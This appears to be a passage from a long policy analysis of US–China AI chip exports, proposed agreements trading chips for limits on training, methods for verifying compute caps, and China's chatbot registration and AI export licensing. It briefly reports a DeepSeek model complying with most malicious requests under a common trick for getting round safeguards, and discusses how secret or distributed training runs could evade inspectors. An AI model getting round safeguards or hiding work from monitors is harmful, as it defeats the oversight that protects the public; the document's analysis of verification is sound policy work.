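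Chris McGuire, a former US official, called it "astonishing" that over 30% of the chips sent to China had gone to companies on the Pentagon's list of alleged Chinese military companies. His figure matches the approvals for Tencent, Alibaba, Baidu and the carmaker BYD, which add up to 272,000 chips, or 31% of the total. But that total counts approvals rather than shipments, and some of the buyers joined the list only after the department had cleared their licences. Mast's complaint that Nvidia's applications named two suspected smuggling fronts is more troubling, because screening was supposed to catch such buyers. The New York Times found both firms' offices empty.

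Huang resigned on 12 November over his ties to a former executive of Megaspeed, the Singapore company suspected of diverting Nvidia chips. The news drew attention to unpunished smuggling and strengthened calls for a tougher policy. Within a week, the Commerce Department had restricted rentals, Nvidia had stopped its licensed shipments and Mast's committee had published the licence records.

Bessent had publicly criticised the Commerce Department for being slow to restrict Megaspeed, but he saw no need for further limits on selling older chips. So the H200 policy remained in place, at least formally.

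### What the United States asked in return

The conditions on the H200 concerned money and security. A Chinese developer that met them could use the chips to train a model of any size, skip safety tests and publish the weights. Since China did not have to accept any limit on AI to get the chips, the case shows how much it wanted them but not what limits it would have accepted in exchange.

It also shows that the side payment S in Barrett's condition depends on who is judging its value. In the earlier invented example, a country with no trade loss to avoid would need a side payment of at least 80 to join. Suppose access to chips is worth 90 to its AI developers, but its government puts the harm to domestic chipmakers and the risk of dependence at 50:

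S = 90 − 50 = 40

China stays out, although its AI developers would have gladly accepted the offer. China's chemical ministry had a similar worry about imported CFC substitutes, but the Multilateral Fund could address it by paying for conversions and closures. The H200 licences gave Chinese chipmakers nothing, and buyers had to pay for the chips themselves.

Beijing's reluctance may also be partly tactical. A government that expects to negotiate over chips gets better terms if it seems not to need them, and turning down most of the chips it is offered helps create that impression. But refusing them leaves Chinese developers short of computing power in the meantime.

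Beijing's preference for training chips also complicates any exchange of chips for limits. A common limit on AI would probably restrict large training runs, so developers that accepted it would have less use for the additional training chips they received in return. They could still use the chips to run their models, but Beijing wants to keep that work for Chinese chips.

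## Proposals to exchange chips or benefits for limits

Chinese companies got chips under the H200 licences without having to accept any limit on AI. Researchers have drafted agreements that would require one, and in November 2026 OpenAI proposed limits that AI companies could agree among themselves. No government has adopted the researchers' drafts, but they specify what a country would have to do to qualify for chips and who would check, which the American export rules do not.

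### Chips for certified countries

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes a Secure Chips Agreement modelled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Members of that treaty may export nuclear material only to countries that comply with the safeguards of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear plants. Members of the Secure Chips Agreement would likewise export large numbers of the best AI chips only to countries that a new International AI Agency had certified.

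To qualify, a country would have to regulate its own developers to the agency's standards and keep track of its advanced chips. At first, developers would tell their government about any planned training run above a certain size, and later they might need permission. They would also have to guard their models against theft and let outsiders test them before release. The agreement would set no fixed cap on training, although a national regulator could refuse a run it thought too risky.

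The agency would first compare developers' actions with their promises, then monitor chips remotely, and only later inspect data centres. Belfield notes that the IAEA took thirteen years to agree on its own inspection model.

A country that broke the rules would lose access to new chips until it complied again. Belfield thinks this threat would be strong because chips go out of date within years or even months, so nobody could stockpile enough of them. The rise in H200 prices in China suggests that older chips keep their value longer when buyers can't get newer ones. Belfield also describes chips that would slow down or stop without regular signed permission from another party. Exporters could then punish a country through chips it already had. But Chinese regulators were already suspicious of chips that can report their location, and would probably object far more to ones that foreigners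 could switch off.

Unlike the November rule on rented computing power, this agreement would give China a published way to regain access. However, Belfield expects the first version to include American allies but not China, because of general hostility, China's objections to the chip controls and Western fears of Chinese espionage. Those allies would then write the standards China had to meet later, though China sees itself as a co-leader in AI.

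### A cap on training, with China as co-founder

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute propose a much stricter agreement in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). It would limit the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, in order to postpone superintelligence, possibly for decades. They define superintelligence as AI that is substantially smarter than people at every intellectual task, and they believe developers are not on track to make it safe.

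| Operations in the training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| More than 10^24 | Banned |
| 10^22 to 10^24 | Allowed with approval and monitoring |
| Fewer than 10^22 | Allowed freely |

DeepSeek's V3 shows how low this cap is. It needed about 250 billion operations for each token of its training text:

250 billion × 14.8 trillion tokens ≈ 3.7 × 10^24

V3 therefore used nearly four times the computation allowed by the cap, and V4-Pro, which needed about three times as much as V3, used about eleven times the limit. Chinese and American developers could keep running their existing models but could not train new ones with that much computation.

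The agreement would also ban anyone from keeping more than the equivalent of 16 H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored site. By comparison, the November rule starts to apply at about 760. Sixteen chips are too few to break the cap in any reasonable time. V3 took 2,788,000 chip-hours, so at the same efficiency a run at the cap would take

2,788,000 ÷ 3.7 ≈ 754,000 chip-hours

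or more than five years on 16 chips.

The United States and China would be the first members of an Executive Council governing the agreement, and each could independently verify the other's compliance. At first, inspectors would have continuous physical access to the chips. The agreement would also restrict some research, because better algorithms could make models more capable without larger training runs. Officials would check compliance with these restrictions through interviews and whistleblowers. Countries that refused to join or broke the rules could face sanctions, visa bans and loss of chip supplies. If these measures failed, the members would "disrupt" the development of superintelligence.

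This agreement would give China equal status, which suits its view of itself better than Belfield's certificate does, but no payment. Scher and colleagues suggest rewarding other countries with security and access to AI infrastructure, while China and the United States would join because they feared superintelligence. Under Barrett's condition for joining a treaty, the decision would then depend almost entirely on B, the benefit a country gets from its own restraint. For a government that doubts the danger, B is small and the loss from giving up frontier AI is very large.

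Scher and colleagues admit that under their agreement the United States would give up its technological lead, that inspections could leak secrets, that the agreement would mean forgoing useful AI, and that the political will for it does not yet exist. They estimate that an American pause without China would gain only about six months before a Chinese company caught up. A pause by both countries might gain a couple of years before someone else did, so they want the agreement to cover the whole world.

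### A share of the benefits

China might restrain its AI development without equal control or more chips if it could share in what American AI produced. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes a possible future in which China receives earlier models or part of the economic gains while American development is monitored. Inspection would fall mainly on American developers, rather than on China as in most proposals, because China would want to know that they were not using its restraint to build something dangerous.

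Scher and Thiergart mainly study how countries could check such promises, and leave aside benefit sharing and enforcement. The obvious penalties are for the United States to stop the payments and for China to resume its own training. These would work better against an early breach than a late one, because if the United States secretly got far ahead, China could not recover its position by cancelling the deal.

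Scher and Thiergart point out that the United States might not need an agreement if strict chip controls and very good security kept everyone else behind. Washington could then control frontier AI through domestic law, at least for a while. This looks less realistic now than when they wrote, because the best Chinese models are only months behind.

### What the payer gains

Barrett's condition describes the country that receives a side payment. The country that pays also has to come out ahead. It gains from the agreement if

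V > P + H

where

- V is what the limits are worth to the payer, after subtracting the cost of obeying them itself.
- P is what the payment costs it.
- H is the harm the payment does to its security.

For the donors to the Multilateral Fund, H was close to zero, because a Chinese refrigerator factory that used a different coolant threatened nobody. With chips, H is almost the entire cost, because they would help a military rival train and run better models. P can even be negative, since Nvidia makes a profit on each sale and the US government wanted a quarter of the revenue from the H200.

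A payment can also be worth more or less to the recipient than it costs the payer. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the payer values the limits at 100 and the recipient will accept only a payment it values at 80 or more.

| Payment | Worth to recipient | P | H | Payer's gain | Result |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---|
| Cash | 80 | 80 | 10 | 10 | Both accept |
| Chips sold outright | 90 | 0 | 110 | −10 | Payer refuses |
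| Chips kept under supervision | 60 | 5 | 30 | 65 | Recipient refuses |
| Access to models | 40 | 5 | 20 | 75 | Recipient refuses |
| New medicines and a share of profits | 30 | 25 | 5 | 70 | Recipient refuses |
| Supervised chips, medicines and profits | 90 | 30 | 35 | 35 | Both accept |

Supervision makes the chips less valuable to the recipient, which can't use them freely, but it reduces the harm to the provider by much more. The provider can then add something fairly harmless to make up for the lost value. The figures assume that the supervisor would notice misuse. If it would not, H for the supervised chips rises towards 110 and the combined offer fails too.

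Cash would probably do worse in practice than it does in the table. The $150 million paid to close China's CFC production would cover about two and a half days of ByteDance's reported spending plan for 2026. A payment large enough to matter would be many billions of dollars, and Congress would have to approve it for a country that many members regard as an adversary.

Americans also disagree about the size of H. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, says he wants the United States to coordinate with China on AI safety "while also holding the line on export controls". He argues that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. That position rules out offering chips in exchange for limits, but leaves room for offering medicines, money or shared safety research. In *The Race to What?* (2026), Bauschard agrees that the United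 States cannot stop while China continues, but calls the danger of a Chinese lead "more asserted than demonstrated". He asks how a small advantage in models would lead to military domination when factories, energy and alliances matter too.

If Bauschard is right, selling chips harms the United States less than Amodei thinks. But the value of the limits (V) may also be smaller, because part of the reason to limit Chinese AI is that it could be so powerful. Someone who expects AI to decide wars should put a high value on both the limits and the chips. So the case for a trade depends more on whether the limits would remove the danger the chips create than on how dangerous a Chinese lead would be.

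### How inspectors could check a limit

Suppose two countries agree to a cap on training. Scher and Thiergart describe several methods, which inspectors could combine in this order:

1. Find the chips. Countries declare what they have, and inspectors count the chips, install cameras and compare the totals with factory and sales records. New chips could also prove roughly where they are by signing a reply to a server at a known place. No signal travels faster than about 300 kilometres per millisecond, so a chip that answers within two milliseconds is at most 300 kilometres away.
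2. Set aside the computers that cannot do large training runs, such as those with ordinary chips or very few AI chips.
3. Make each remaining data centre keep a record of what its chips did and for how long.
4. Repeat a sample of the recorded work in a data centre that both countries trust, to see whether it gives the same results.
5. Slow the connections between groups of chips. A group of 128 could exchange data quickly among themselves but only slowly with the outside, which is enough for answering questions in text but not for training a large model together.
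6. Interview staff and protect whistleblowers, who may know about work that never appears in the records.

The inspectors then add up the unaccounted-for chip-hours and check whether they would be enough to break the cap. This test is demanding because a data centre with 10,000 H100s has 87.6 million chip-hours in a year, and a run at the proposed cap of 10^24 operations would take only about 754,000 of them at V3's efficiency.

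754,000 ÷ 87,600,000 ≈ 0.9%

The inspectors would therefore have to account for more than 99% of the year's work at this one site. In a country with a hundred such sites, they would have to account for an even larger share, because a developer could spread a secret run across several of them. Scher and Thiergart consider such distributed training one of the hardest problems, and say that even sites with around 5,000 chips may need monitoring.

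Records of chip sales would also miss some chips. Such records work well when a few companies outside China make all the chips, but SMIC now makes Huawei's Ascend chips in China. Inspectors would need access to SMIC's factories, or would have to trust China's figures. They would also have to find the chips that smugglers had already brought into the country, which are missing from even honest Chinese records.

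A cap on the main training run does not cover everything that makes a model capable. The further training that turned V3 into R1 took only 147,000 chip-hours, a fifth of what a run at the cap would take. Scher and Thiergart concentrate on the main run, but say that countries may later have to monitor further training and the use of finished models too. Improvements in algorithms are harder to detect, because a researcher can develop an idea on a few chips and leave with it in their head. As algorithms improve, a cap that is safe this year may not be safe in three years, even if everyone obeys it.

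Scher and Thiergart nevertheless think that countries with enough political will could probably verify many agreements, even soon. Most of the technical methods need years of development, although they estimate that engineers could design and test one kind of tamper-proof monitoring device in under two years and then fit it to existing chips. In the meantime, physical access can often replace technology. Inspectors could start counting chips and installing cameras immediately. Chatham House thinks China cannot accept this kind of access, so the methods that are ready first are also the hardest to negotiate.

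### Limits agreed among the companies

Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI would start with developers instead of governments. In *People must remain in control of the future*, which OpenAI published on 30 November 2026, they proposed that developers agree on limits to how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. The limits could rise as safety methods improved, and a developer would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each one. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reports that the post does not specify where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a company that broke it.

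The suggested measure is perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts text. If a model typically gives the correct next token a probability of one in four, its perplexity is four, and lower is better. Researchers often use loss, a closely related number that falls as perplexity falls. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had argued for a shared measure eight days earlier and published OpenAI's figures (Pachocki 2026, *Perplexity and Intelligence*).

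Anthropic's chief science officer replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's loss figures in return and offered to work on shared measures, but argued that loss makes a poor limit by itself. He said that it misses much of what makes models capable, that companies could easily game it, and that limiting it would push them towards more reinforcement learning, the later stage of training by trial and error.

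*预训练损失为啥防不住强化学习带来的AI失对齐风险呢？* (极客慢生活, 2026) reproduces some of his figures, which make the first problem clear. The scores come from Anthropic's internal index of general ability.

| Model | Loss | Ability score |
|---|---:|---:|
| GPT-4o | 0.902–0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.902–0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902–0.904 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit at a loss of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which was the more capable model.

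A cap on loss could still be useful as one limit among several. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* estimates that open-weight models with the same perplexity have improved about half as fast as the best open-weight models overall. If that held under a cap, progress that now takes a year would take about 23 months, or between 16 and 34 months given the uncertainty in the estimate. Companies might improve their models faster than this once reinforcement learning was the only way left to do so.

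A perplexity limit on Chinese developers would have one clear advantage over a cap on computing power. DeepSeek's methods get more out of each chip, and that improvement would show up in a better prediction score but not in a count of chips or operations. A METR researcher quoted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) prefers perplexity to computing power for a similar reason. Anyone can also test an open-weight model without visiting a data centre, if the developer releases the version from before reinforcement learning. However, the test would come too late to stop the training, and it would miss much of what a developer gained from distillation in the last stages of training.

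OpenAI says that "every frontier lab" should be willing to make its commitment, a phrase broad enough to cover DeepSeek or Moonshot. So far the exchange has been between two American companies, and Kaplan's charts show only their models. Anthropic treats China separately. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) proposes that companies in democratic countries first agree on limits with their governments' support. The third step is to coordinate with authoritarian governments as far as possible, though Amodei does not insist on a strict order.

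Altman also seems to want governments involved. 虎嗅网's *Sam Altman内部讨论超级智能治理三条路径 并称OpenAI不能主动失去竞争优势* (2026) relays a report that he told staff in October that he favoured an international regulator like the IAEA, but that OpenAI could not give up its competitive position while it waited for everyone to agree. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic are planning a body to set standards for frontier AI, but they disagree about whether it should test models itself.

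A pledge among American companies could make a wider agreement easier to reach by showing which measures work. But it would give Chinese developers little reason to join, because a company that stayed out would face no penalty and would gain on rivals that had slowed down. OpenAI makes a similar argument about cautious companies in general, and says it paused work on its most capable models in September "at a real competitive cost".

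### Cheating, Taiwan and paying for threats

China might take the chips and break the limits. Yearly instalments that depend on results, like the Multilateral Fund's, would reduce this risk, though they suit rented computing power better than chips sold outright. Instalments would also protect China, because it could stop observing the limits if the United States stopped supplying computing power. China has reason to doubt American promises after the reversals over the H20.

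Exchanging chips or benefits for limits works only if each side notices a breach before it matters. A secret two-month training run could start and finish between yearly inspections, and the resulting model would fit on a few disks. Delivering the chips or benefits in smaller, more frequent instalments would help, but not if inspectors missed the run altogether.

Any agreement about chips also needs Taiwan's cooperation, because the Taiwanese company TSMC makes most of the world's advanced AI chips. But Beijing claims the island as part of China and would not sign a treaty beside it as an equal state. The World Trade Organization provides a precedent for handling the legal problem, since Taiwan joined in 2002 as a "separate customs territory", a few weeks after China became a member. The strategic problem is harder. Belfield counts on continued cooperation from Taiwan, Japan, South Korea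 and the Netherlands, and a war over Taiwan would end much of the chip supply he wants to use as a reward. China would have more to lose from a war if an agreement gave it reliable access to those chips than if it were permanently denied them.

Some people will also object that paying a country to stop building dangerous AI rewards it for threatening to build it, and may encourage others to make the same threat. This objection is weaker than it sounds for China, because its AI developers, like the CFC makers, have customers and would continue without any payment. Beijing is therefore not creating a threat in order to be paid to remove it. Fixing the total payment, as the CFC agreement did, would also discourage people from starting new projects for the money. For countries that began later, Scher and colleagues would use sanctions where rewards were not enough.

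Beijing could make the same complaint about the United States. If Washington restricts chip exports to China and then offers to lift the restrictions in return for limits on Chinese AI, it is asking China to make concessions to end a harm that the United States created. Limits that also bound American developers would answer part of that complaint, because China would gain more from its restraint than a return to the trade it had before 2022.

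## China's registration and export licensing of AI models

If China accepted a limit on AI, its government would have to make DeepSeek, Moonshot and their competitors obey it. For CFCs, Beijing used quota licences that set how much each factory could make. Chinese regulators already check chatbots before the public can use them, and in October 2026 two ministries proposed licences for exporting some AI technology. Both systems apply when a model or its technology leaves the company that made it, and neither limits what the company may train.

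### Registering a chatbot

China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services took effect in August 2023. They cover services that generate text, images, sound or video for the public in mainland China. A provider whose service could sway public opinion or mobilise people must assess the service's safety and register it with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator. In practice, this requirement applies to nearly every general chatbot.

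The provider applies to the CAC's office in its province, which reviews the model before the CAC's national office does. Chinese law treats registration as a filing rather than a licence, but in practice the CAC can refuse it. The CAC can send an application back and order an unregistered service to shut down. An app that runs on someone else's registered model needs only a simpler local registration.

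The CAC had registered 346 services by the end of March 2025 and more than 600 by November. Only seven or eight Chinese companies can train a large general-purpose model, so most of these services are smaller or more specialised.

The measures exempt companies and research institutes that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in China. A developer can therefore train a model of any size, and let its own staff use it, without registering anything. A service offered only to foreigners is exempt too.

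### What the tests cover

A national standards committee set out the tests in early 2024 in a document called TC260-003. The document lists 31 risks and requires the provider to have at least 2,000 test questions covering all of them, with a minimum number for each risk.

| Group of risks | Risks | Minimum questions |
|---|---:|---:|
| Content that violates "core socialist values" | 8 | 400 |
| Discrimination | 9 | 450 |
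| Commercial violations, such as revealing trade secrets | 5 | 100 |
| Violations of people's rights, such as privacy | 7 | 140 |
| Unreliable answers in sensitive uses, such as medicine | 2 | 40 |
| Total | 31 | 1,130 |

Testers ask the model at least 1,000 questions, and at least 90% of its answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of a set of questions it should not answer, and no more than 5% of a set it should answer. The second set includes questions about China's political system and history, so a model can't pass by refusing to discuss China at all.

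The "core socialist values" group accounts for 26% of the risks and 35% of the minimum number of questions. Three of its eight risks are plainly political: inciting people to overthrow the state, harming national security or the country's image, and promoting separatism. The others include terrorism, ethnic hatred, pornography and false information.

None of the 31 risks is a dangerous capability, such as skill at hacking or designing weapons. The document does tell providers to watch for models that can deceive people, copy themselves, or help someone write malware or make biological or chemical weapons. But it sets no test for these abilities and no level at which a provider must stop.

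A national standard replaced the document in November 2025 and kept much of its approach. Other rules have dealt mainly with how people use AI. Since September 2025, providers have had to label AI-generated content. In 2026 China banned virtual romantic partners for under-18s and required these chatbots to remind adult users every two hours that they are not talking to a human, according to *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球* (Rong Zhihui, 2026).

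Some newer documents come closer to addressing dangerous capabilities. A government-backed safety framework of September 2025 covers the risk of people losing control of AI, but it is only advisory. Amendments to the Cybersecurity Law, in force since January 2026, call for better monitoring of AI risks but don't define which models are too risky. 国家标准委 (2026), the national standards body, has ordered work on 29 mandatory standards, the first on safety requirements for AI agents. The State Council's legislative plan for 2026 also calls for faster work on AI laws, including rules on computing power, according to PolicyCN's *standardising application and innovative development of AI agents*. A limit on training would fit most naturally in a law on computing power.

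### Voluntary commitments

Chinese developers have promised more than these rules require. In December 2024, 17 companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.AI, signed safety commitments drafted by the government-backed AI Industry Alliance of China. They agreed to set up safety teams, test their models for dangerous behaviour, protect their data and systems, and be more open about their work. The commitments do not specify any capability that would require a company to stop.

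Z.AI had already made a stronger promise at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, as the only Chinese company among the first 16 signatories. The signatories agreed to publish the level of risk they would consider intolerable, and not to develop or release a model if they could not keep its risk below that level. Z.AI missed the February 2025 deadline for publishing.

Evidence of compliance since then is mixed. In the summer of 2025 the Future of Life Institute, an American campaign group, gave both Z.AI and DeepSeek an F for safety, while the best American company got a C+. The graders relied heavily on what companies publish, which put Chinese firms at a disadvantage because such disclosure is less common in China. DeepSeek has since paid Concordia AI to assess a version of V4 Pro, the clearest sign that a Chinese developer has done what it promised. But in the American government's 2025 tests,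 one DeepSeek model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests when testers used a common trick for getting round safeguards, so its protection against deliberate misuse was still weak.

### The talks before the export proposal

China has controlled technology exports through a catalogue since 2001. 商务部 (2025), the commerce ministry, explains that companies may not export anything on the prohibited list and need a licence, which the ministry can refuse, for anything on the restricted list. They can export all other technology freely and only have to register the contract.

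The catalogue has given Beijing a veto before. In August 2020, while the Trump administration was trying to force ByteDance to sell TikTok's American business, Beijing added personalised recommendation technology to the restricted list, so ByteDance could not sell TikTok's algorithm without its permission. CSET's *Chinese Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export* (2025), a translation from a research centre at Georgetown University, interprets the addition of battery technologies in 2025 as a sign that China was confident of leading the world in them.

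Officials began discussing similar controls on AI models in June 2026. According to Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China’s AI Export Controls*, the commerce ministry led the talks, which included the state planning agency and companies such as Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.AI. The options ranged from light registration for basic tools to keeping the most capable future models inside China. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) cites a July Reuters report that officials were considering limits on foreign access even to unreleased models. According to TechRepublic's *China Considers Export Controls on AI Models, Training Data and Chip Technology* (2026), the Financial Times reported that the ministry was also consulting on training data and chip designs.

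AsiaOne reports that models like Anthropic's Mythos had made officials worry about AI-assisted cyberattacks, which gave Beijing a security reason to act. The United States had also restricted its own models in June, when the Commerce Department asked Anthropic to bar foreigners from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, but it soon lifted the restriction (Chan 2026, *China implements 'necessary' restrictions on AI, chips and solar power exports*).

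### What the ministries proposed in October

On 16 October the commerce and science ministries proposed adding 40 technologies to the catalogue, 23 of them in AI and the rest in solar power and biomedicine. The proposal would prohibit exports of 14 of the 40 and restrict exports of the other 26.

For large models, the first test is the training data. The draft would prohibit exports of models trained on China's "core data", the legal category for the data most sensitive to national security, and restrict exports of those trained on the less sensitive "important data". The ban would depend on the data, not on a model's size or power. An expert quoted in Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) says the draft prohibits "core large models", but this does not necessarily mean China's best models.

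The draft would also restrict a large model's core technology if the model meets any one of these conditions, according to Rong:

- Its training took at least 10^26 operations.
- It has at least 2 trillion parameters.
- It ranks among the ten most capable models in the world.

DeepSeek's V4-Pro took roughly 1.1 × 10^25 operations, about a ninth of the first threshold. It also has only 1.6 trillion parameters, but Rong puts it in the top ten. Kimi K3, Alibaba's Qwen 3.8-Max and the search company Baidu's ERNIE 5.0 all exceed 2 trillion parameters.

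The ranking test suits export policy because it applies to whichever models are most advanced at the time. It would make a poor safety limit, because a dangerous model would drop out of the top ten once enough better ones appeared, while remaining just as dangerous.

Agents have separate thresholds. One covers planning technology that can divide a job into at least 20 steps with a required level of accuracy, and another covers systems that coordinate at least 60 agents at once. The draft would prohibit exports of high-performing agents built mainly for defence, critical infrastructure or core government work. It would also restrict some chip designs and the technology for running clusters of at least 10,000 AI chips.

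The way a model reaches foreign users matters as much as its capability. The commerce ministry told journalists that the test is whether restricted technology moves from China to another country (央视新闻, *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问*, 2026). The ministry's answers imply the following rules for a model on the restricted list.

| What the developer does | Treatment under the draft | Can the ministry refuse? |
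|---|---|---|
| Lets foreigners use the model through an app, website or programming interface | Outside the controls | No |
| Continues to share weights it has already published | Outside the controls | No |
| Publishes new weights | Automatic licence | Hardly |
| Runs the model on its own cloud abroad | Automatic licence possible | Hardly, if it qualifies |
| Installs the model on a foreign customer's servers | Ordinary licence | Yes |

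A developer could therefore release a model to everyone in the world almost automatically, but might need to wait for permission to install it for one customer in Singapore. For safety, publication should face the stricter control, because nobody can take back published weights. The rules make more sense as industrial policy, because open models spread Chinese technology and win influence abroad, while a private transfer could give a foreign competitor knowledge that the developer has kept secret. Cui Fan, a Chinese trade professor, told Global Times that the catalogue helps stop others "cherry-picking" advanced technology.

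Safety is still a stated aim. The ministry says it wants to keep AI under human control, and the draft would ban exports of technology that uses AI to generate and alter malicious code. The ministry also promises to ease exports of technology that members of the World AI Cooperation Organisation need for training, sharing technology and drafting rules together. Like the Montreal Protocol, this would give countries a benefit for joining. But in its answers the ministry mentions no limit on AI that members would have to accept in return.

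### Registration since 16 October

The ministries began asking companies for information before the catalogue was final. The announcement by 商务部 (2026) requires companies to register certain transfers of the listed technologies from the day it was published, including transfers already under way. The transfers covered are sales of ownership, licences for use abroad and changes that put the technology's owner under foreign control, and the ministry can add others.

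Companies themselves decide whether a transfer is covered. They state who will receive the technology, where, for what use and at what price. The announcement requires no safety tests and mentions no power to refuse a registration, so for now the system mainly gives the ministry information about what companies are exporting.

So DeepSeek and MiniMax probably did not receive approval in the usual sense. AsiaOne's *China's DeepSeek, MiniMax win approval for AI global use* (2026) reports that they "won state approval", and the English translation in Stan's *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use* (2026) says they obtained "rights". Both rely on Yuyuan Tantian's *谭谈：“中国AI禁令”是怎么回事* (2026), a post from an account affiliated with state television. The Chinese text says only that the companies completed registration, published models as open source and licensed them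 for use abroad.

They did all this within six days of the announcement, which left little time for a serious safety review. DeepSeek released an updated V4.1-Flash on 17 October, one day after the rule began. If that was the model it registered, the process was very quick, but the post does not name the models.

Public comments closed on 15 November. By early December the ministries had not issued a final AI catalogue, so the licences were still a proposal and the temporary registration continued. China has announced separate export licences for certain legged robots and their components, software and technology. These take effect on 29 December, according to TechNode's *China introduces export controls on certain robots and related technology* (2026).

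### Following a training limit through the system

Suppose China and the United States agree that nobody may use more than 10^26 operations to train a model, and a Chinese developer decides to use twice as many. At the efficiency DeepSeek achieved with V3, 10^24 operations take about 754,000 chip-hours, so the run would need

754,000 × 200 ≈ 151 million chip-hours

or about four months on 50,000 chips like the H100. The table assumes that the October proposal has become law and that China has added nothing else.

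| Step | Chinese rule | Would it stop the developer? |
|---|---|---|
| Buys chips | Beijing approves purchases of H200s | Only if Beijing withholds the chips |
| Trains the model | None on the size of the run | No |
| Lets its staff use the model | Exempt from the 2023 measures | No |
| Offers it to the Chinese public | Registration with the CAC | Only if it fails the content tests |
| Offers it online to foreigners | Exempt from export controls | No |
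| Publishes the weights | Automatic export licence | Probably not |
| Installs it on a foreign company's servers | Ordinary export licence | Yes, if the ministry refuses |

The number of operations would first matter at one of the last two steps, when the developer had to judge whether its model needed a licence. The developer would have broken the limit months before that. The ministry could refuse to let the model leave China, but the developer would still have it and could use it to write code, plan experiments and help train the next model.

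This gap is deliberate. Yuyuan Tantian says the controls target the act of exporting a technology rather than the technology itself. Similarly, the 2023 measures leave out research because their drafters wanted to control what the public sees without slowing development.

Under the CFC quotas, a factory needed a licence before it made the chemical. An AI developer would need an equivalent licence before starting training, and the licence would name the data centre, the chips and the maximum number of operations allowed.

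Unlike the CFC quotas, a uniform cap on the size of each training run would not limit the national total, because a company could train any number of models just below it. To limit the total as well, Beijing could divide a yearly allowance of chip-hours among developers and let them trade it, as the CFC makers traded their quotas. When the CFC factories closed, an inspector could see that their equipment was gone. But a data centre under a training limit would stay open to answer users' questions, so an inspector would have to find out what its chips were doing.

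The October draft offers a useful starting point. It already defines a large training run by its operations and a large cluster by its number of chips. A cluster of 10,000 chips like the H100 would need

75.4 million ÷ 10,000 = 7,540 hours

or about ten months, to reach 10^26 operations. Anyone who wanted to break that cap sooner would need a larger cluster or much better methods. Beijing could therefore begin by requiring licences for training at sites above 10,000 chips, of which there are far fewer than there were foam factories. A lower cap would mean checking many smaller sites, and the rule would also have to cover clusters that Chinese companies rent abroad.

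### Can Beijing command its AI companies?

The Chinese government has forced much larger companies than Moonshot to change course. In November 2020 regulators stopped the share sale of Ant Group, Alibaba's financial affiliate, two days before trading was due to begin. They fined Alibaba 18.2 billion yuan (about $2.8 billion) the following April. In July 2021 they removed the ride-hailing company Didi from app stores days after it listed in New York. That month they also ordered companies that taught school subjects to become non-profit, which destroyed most of a large industry within months.

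Beijing can undo the sale of a company even after the company has moved abroad. Manus, a start-up that makes AI agents, moved its headquarters and main staff to Singapore in 2025, and that December Meta agreed to buy it for $2–2.5 billion. Rong reports that Chinese agencies began investigating within two weeks. In April 2026 they prohibited the deal and ordered the parties to undo it, and in August Manus announced that it was independent again.

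The Communist Party also has influence inside companies. Chinese law requires companies to let party organisations operate within them, and state investors hold 1% stakes with special rights in some internet businesses, including a ByteDance subsidiary. It is hard for outsiders to tell how much these arrangements affect decisions about models, but they at least give officials a way to learn what a company is doing and to say what they want.

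The H200 purchases are better evidence about AI itself, because Beijing made its AI companies accept less computing power than they could have bought. But unofficial sellers offered H200 servers on the mainland during the same months, which suggests that some buyers got around the restriction.

Beijing held back those chips to help Chinese chipmakers, but a limit on training would work against its industrial policy. *China's AI takes off* (2026) describes huge state-backed investment in computing networks, data centres and chip design. In August 2025 the State Council set a target for AI agents and similar products to reach 70% of the population by 2027. A ministry that enforced a training limit would slow an industry that other ministries had orders to expand. The environment agency had a similar conflict with the chemical ministry over CFCs. The earlier crackdowns also frightened investors,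 and the government has since tried to win back private companies.

Local governments have financial interests in the AI industry. Funds belonging to several cities own shares in Z.AI, and many cities have paid for data centres that need customers. During the illegal CFC-11 trade, local officials warned at least one foam maker before inspections, although they had much less to gain from the trade than a city has from a successful AI company. Beijing could avoid some of these conflicts of interest by sending its own inspectors to the few largest sites.

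Companies also help write the rules. Two lawyers who took part in discussions of the October draft told Yuyuan Tantian that it reflected many of the companies' concerns and suggestions. The companies' input probably made the thresholds more practical, since developers know how their systems work, and it may help explain why publishing new weights needs only an automatic licence.

The greatest weakness is independent monitoring. Foreign scientists detected the CFC-11 trade by measuring the air, but they could not detect a secret training run that way. Yuyuan Tantian argues that many research groups and government departments could do safety testing, because it needs far less computing power than training. That is true for models they can obtain, but testing would not help them find one that a company had trained in secret.

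Chinese journalists and campaigners have little freedom to investigate a company that the government wants to protect, and an employee who reported a secret training run to foreigners could face prosecution for leaking state secrets. Beijing's power over its companies would also make it easier to hide a run that the government had ordered. Even if American negotiators were certain that every Chinese developer obeyed Beijing, they would still need evidence from inside the data centres to confirm that Beijing was keeping to the limit.

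## The US–China talks on AI in 2026

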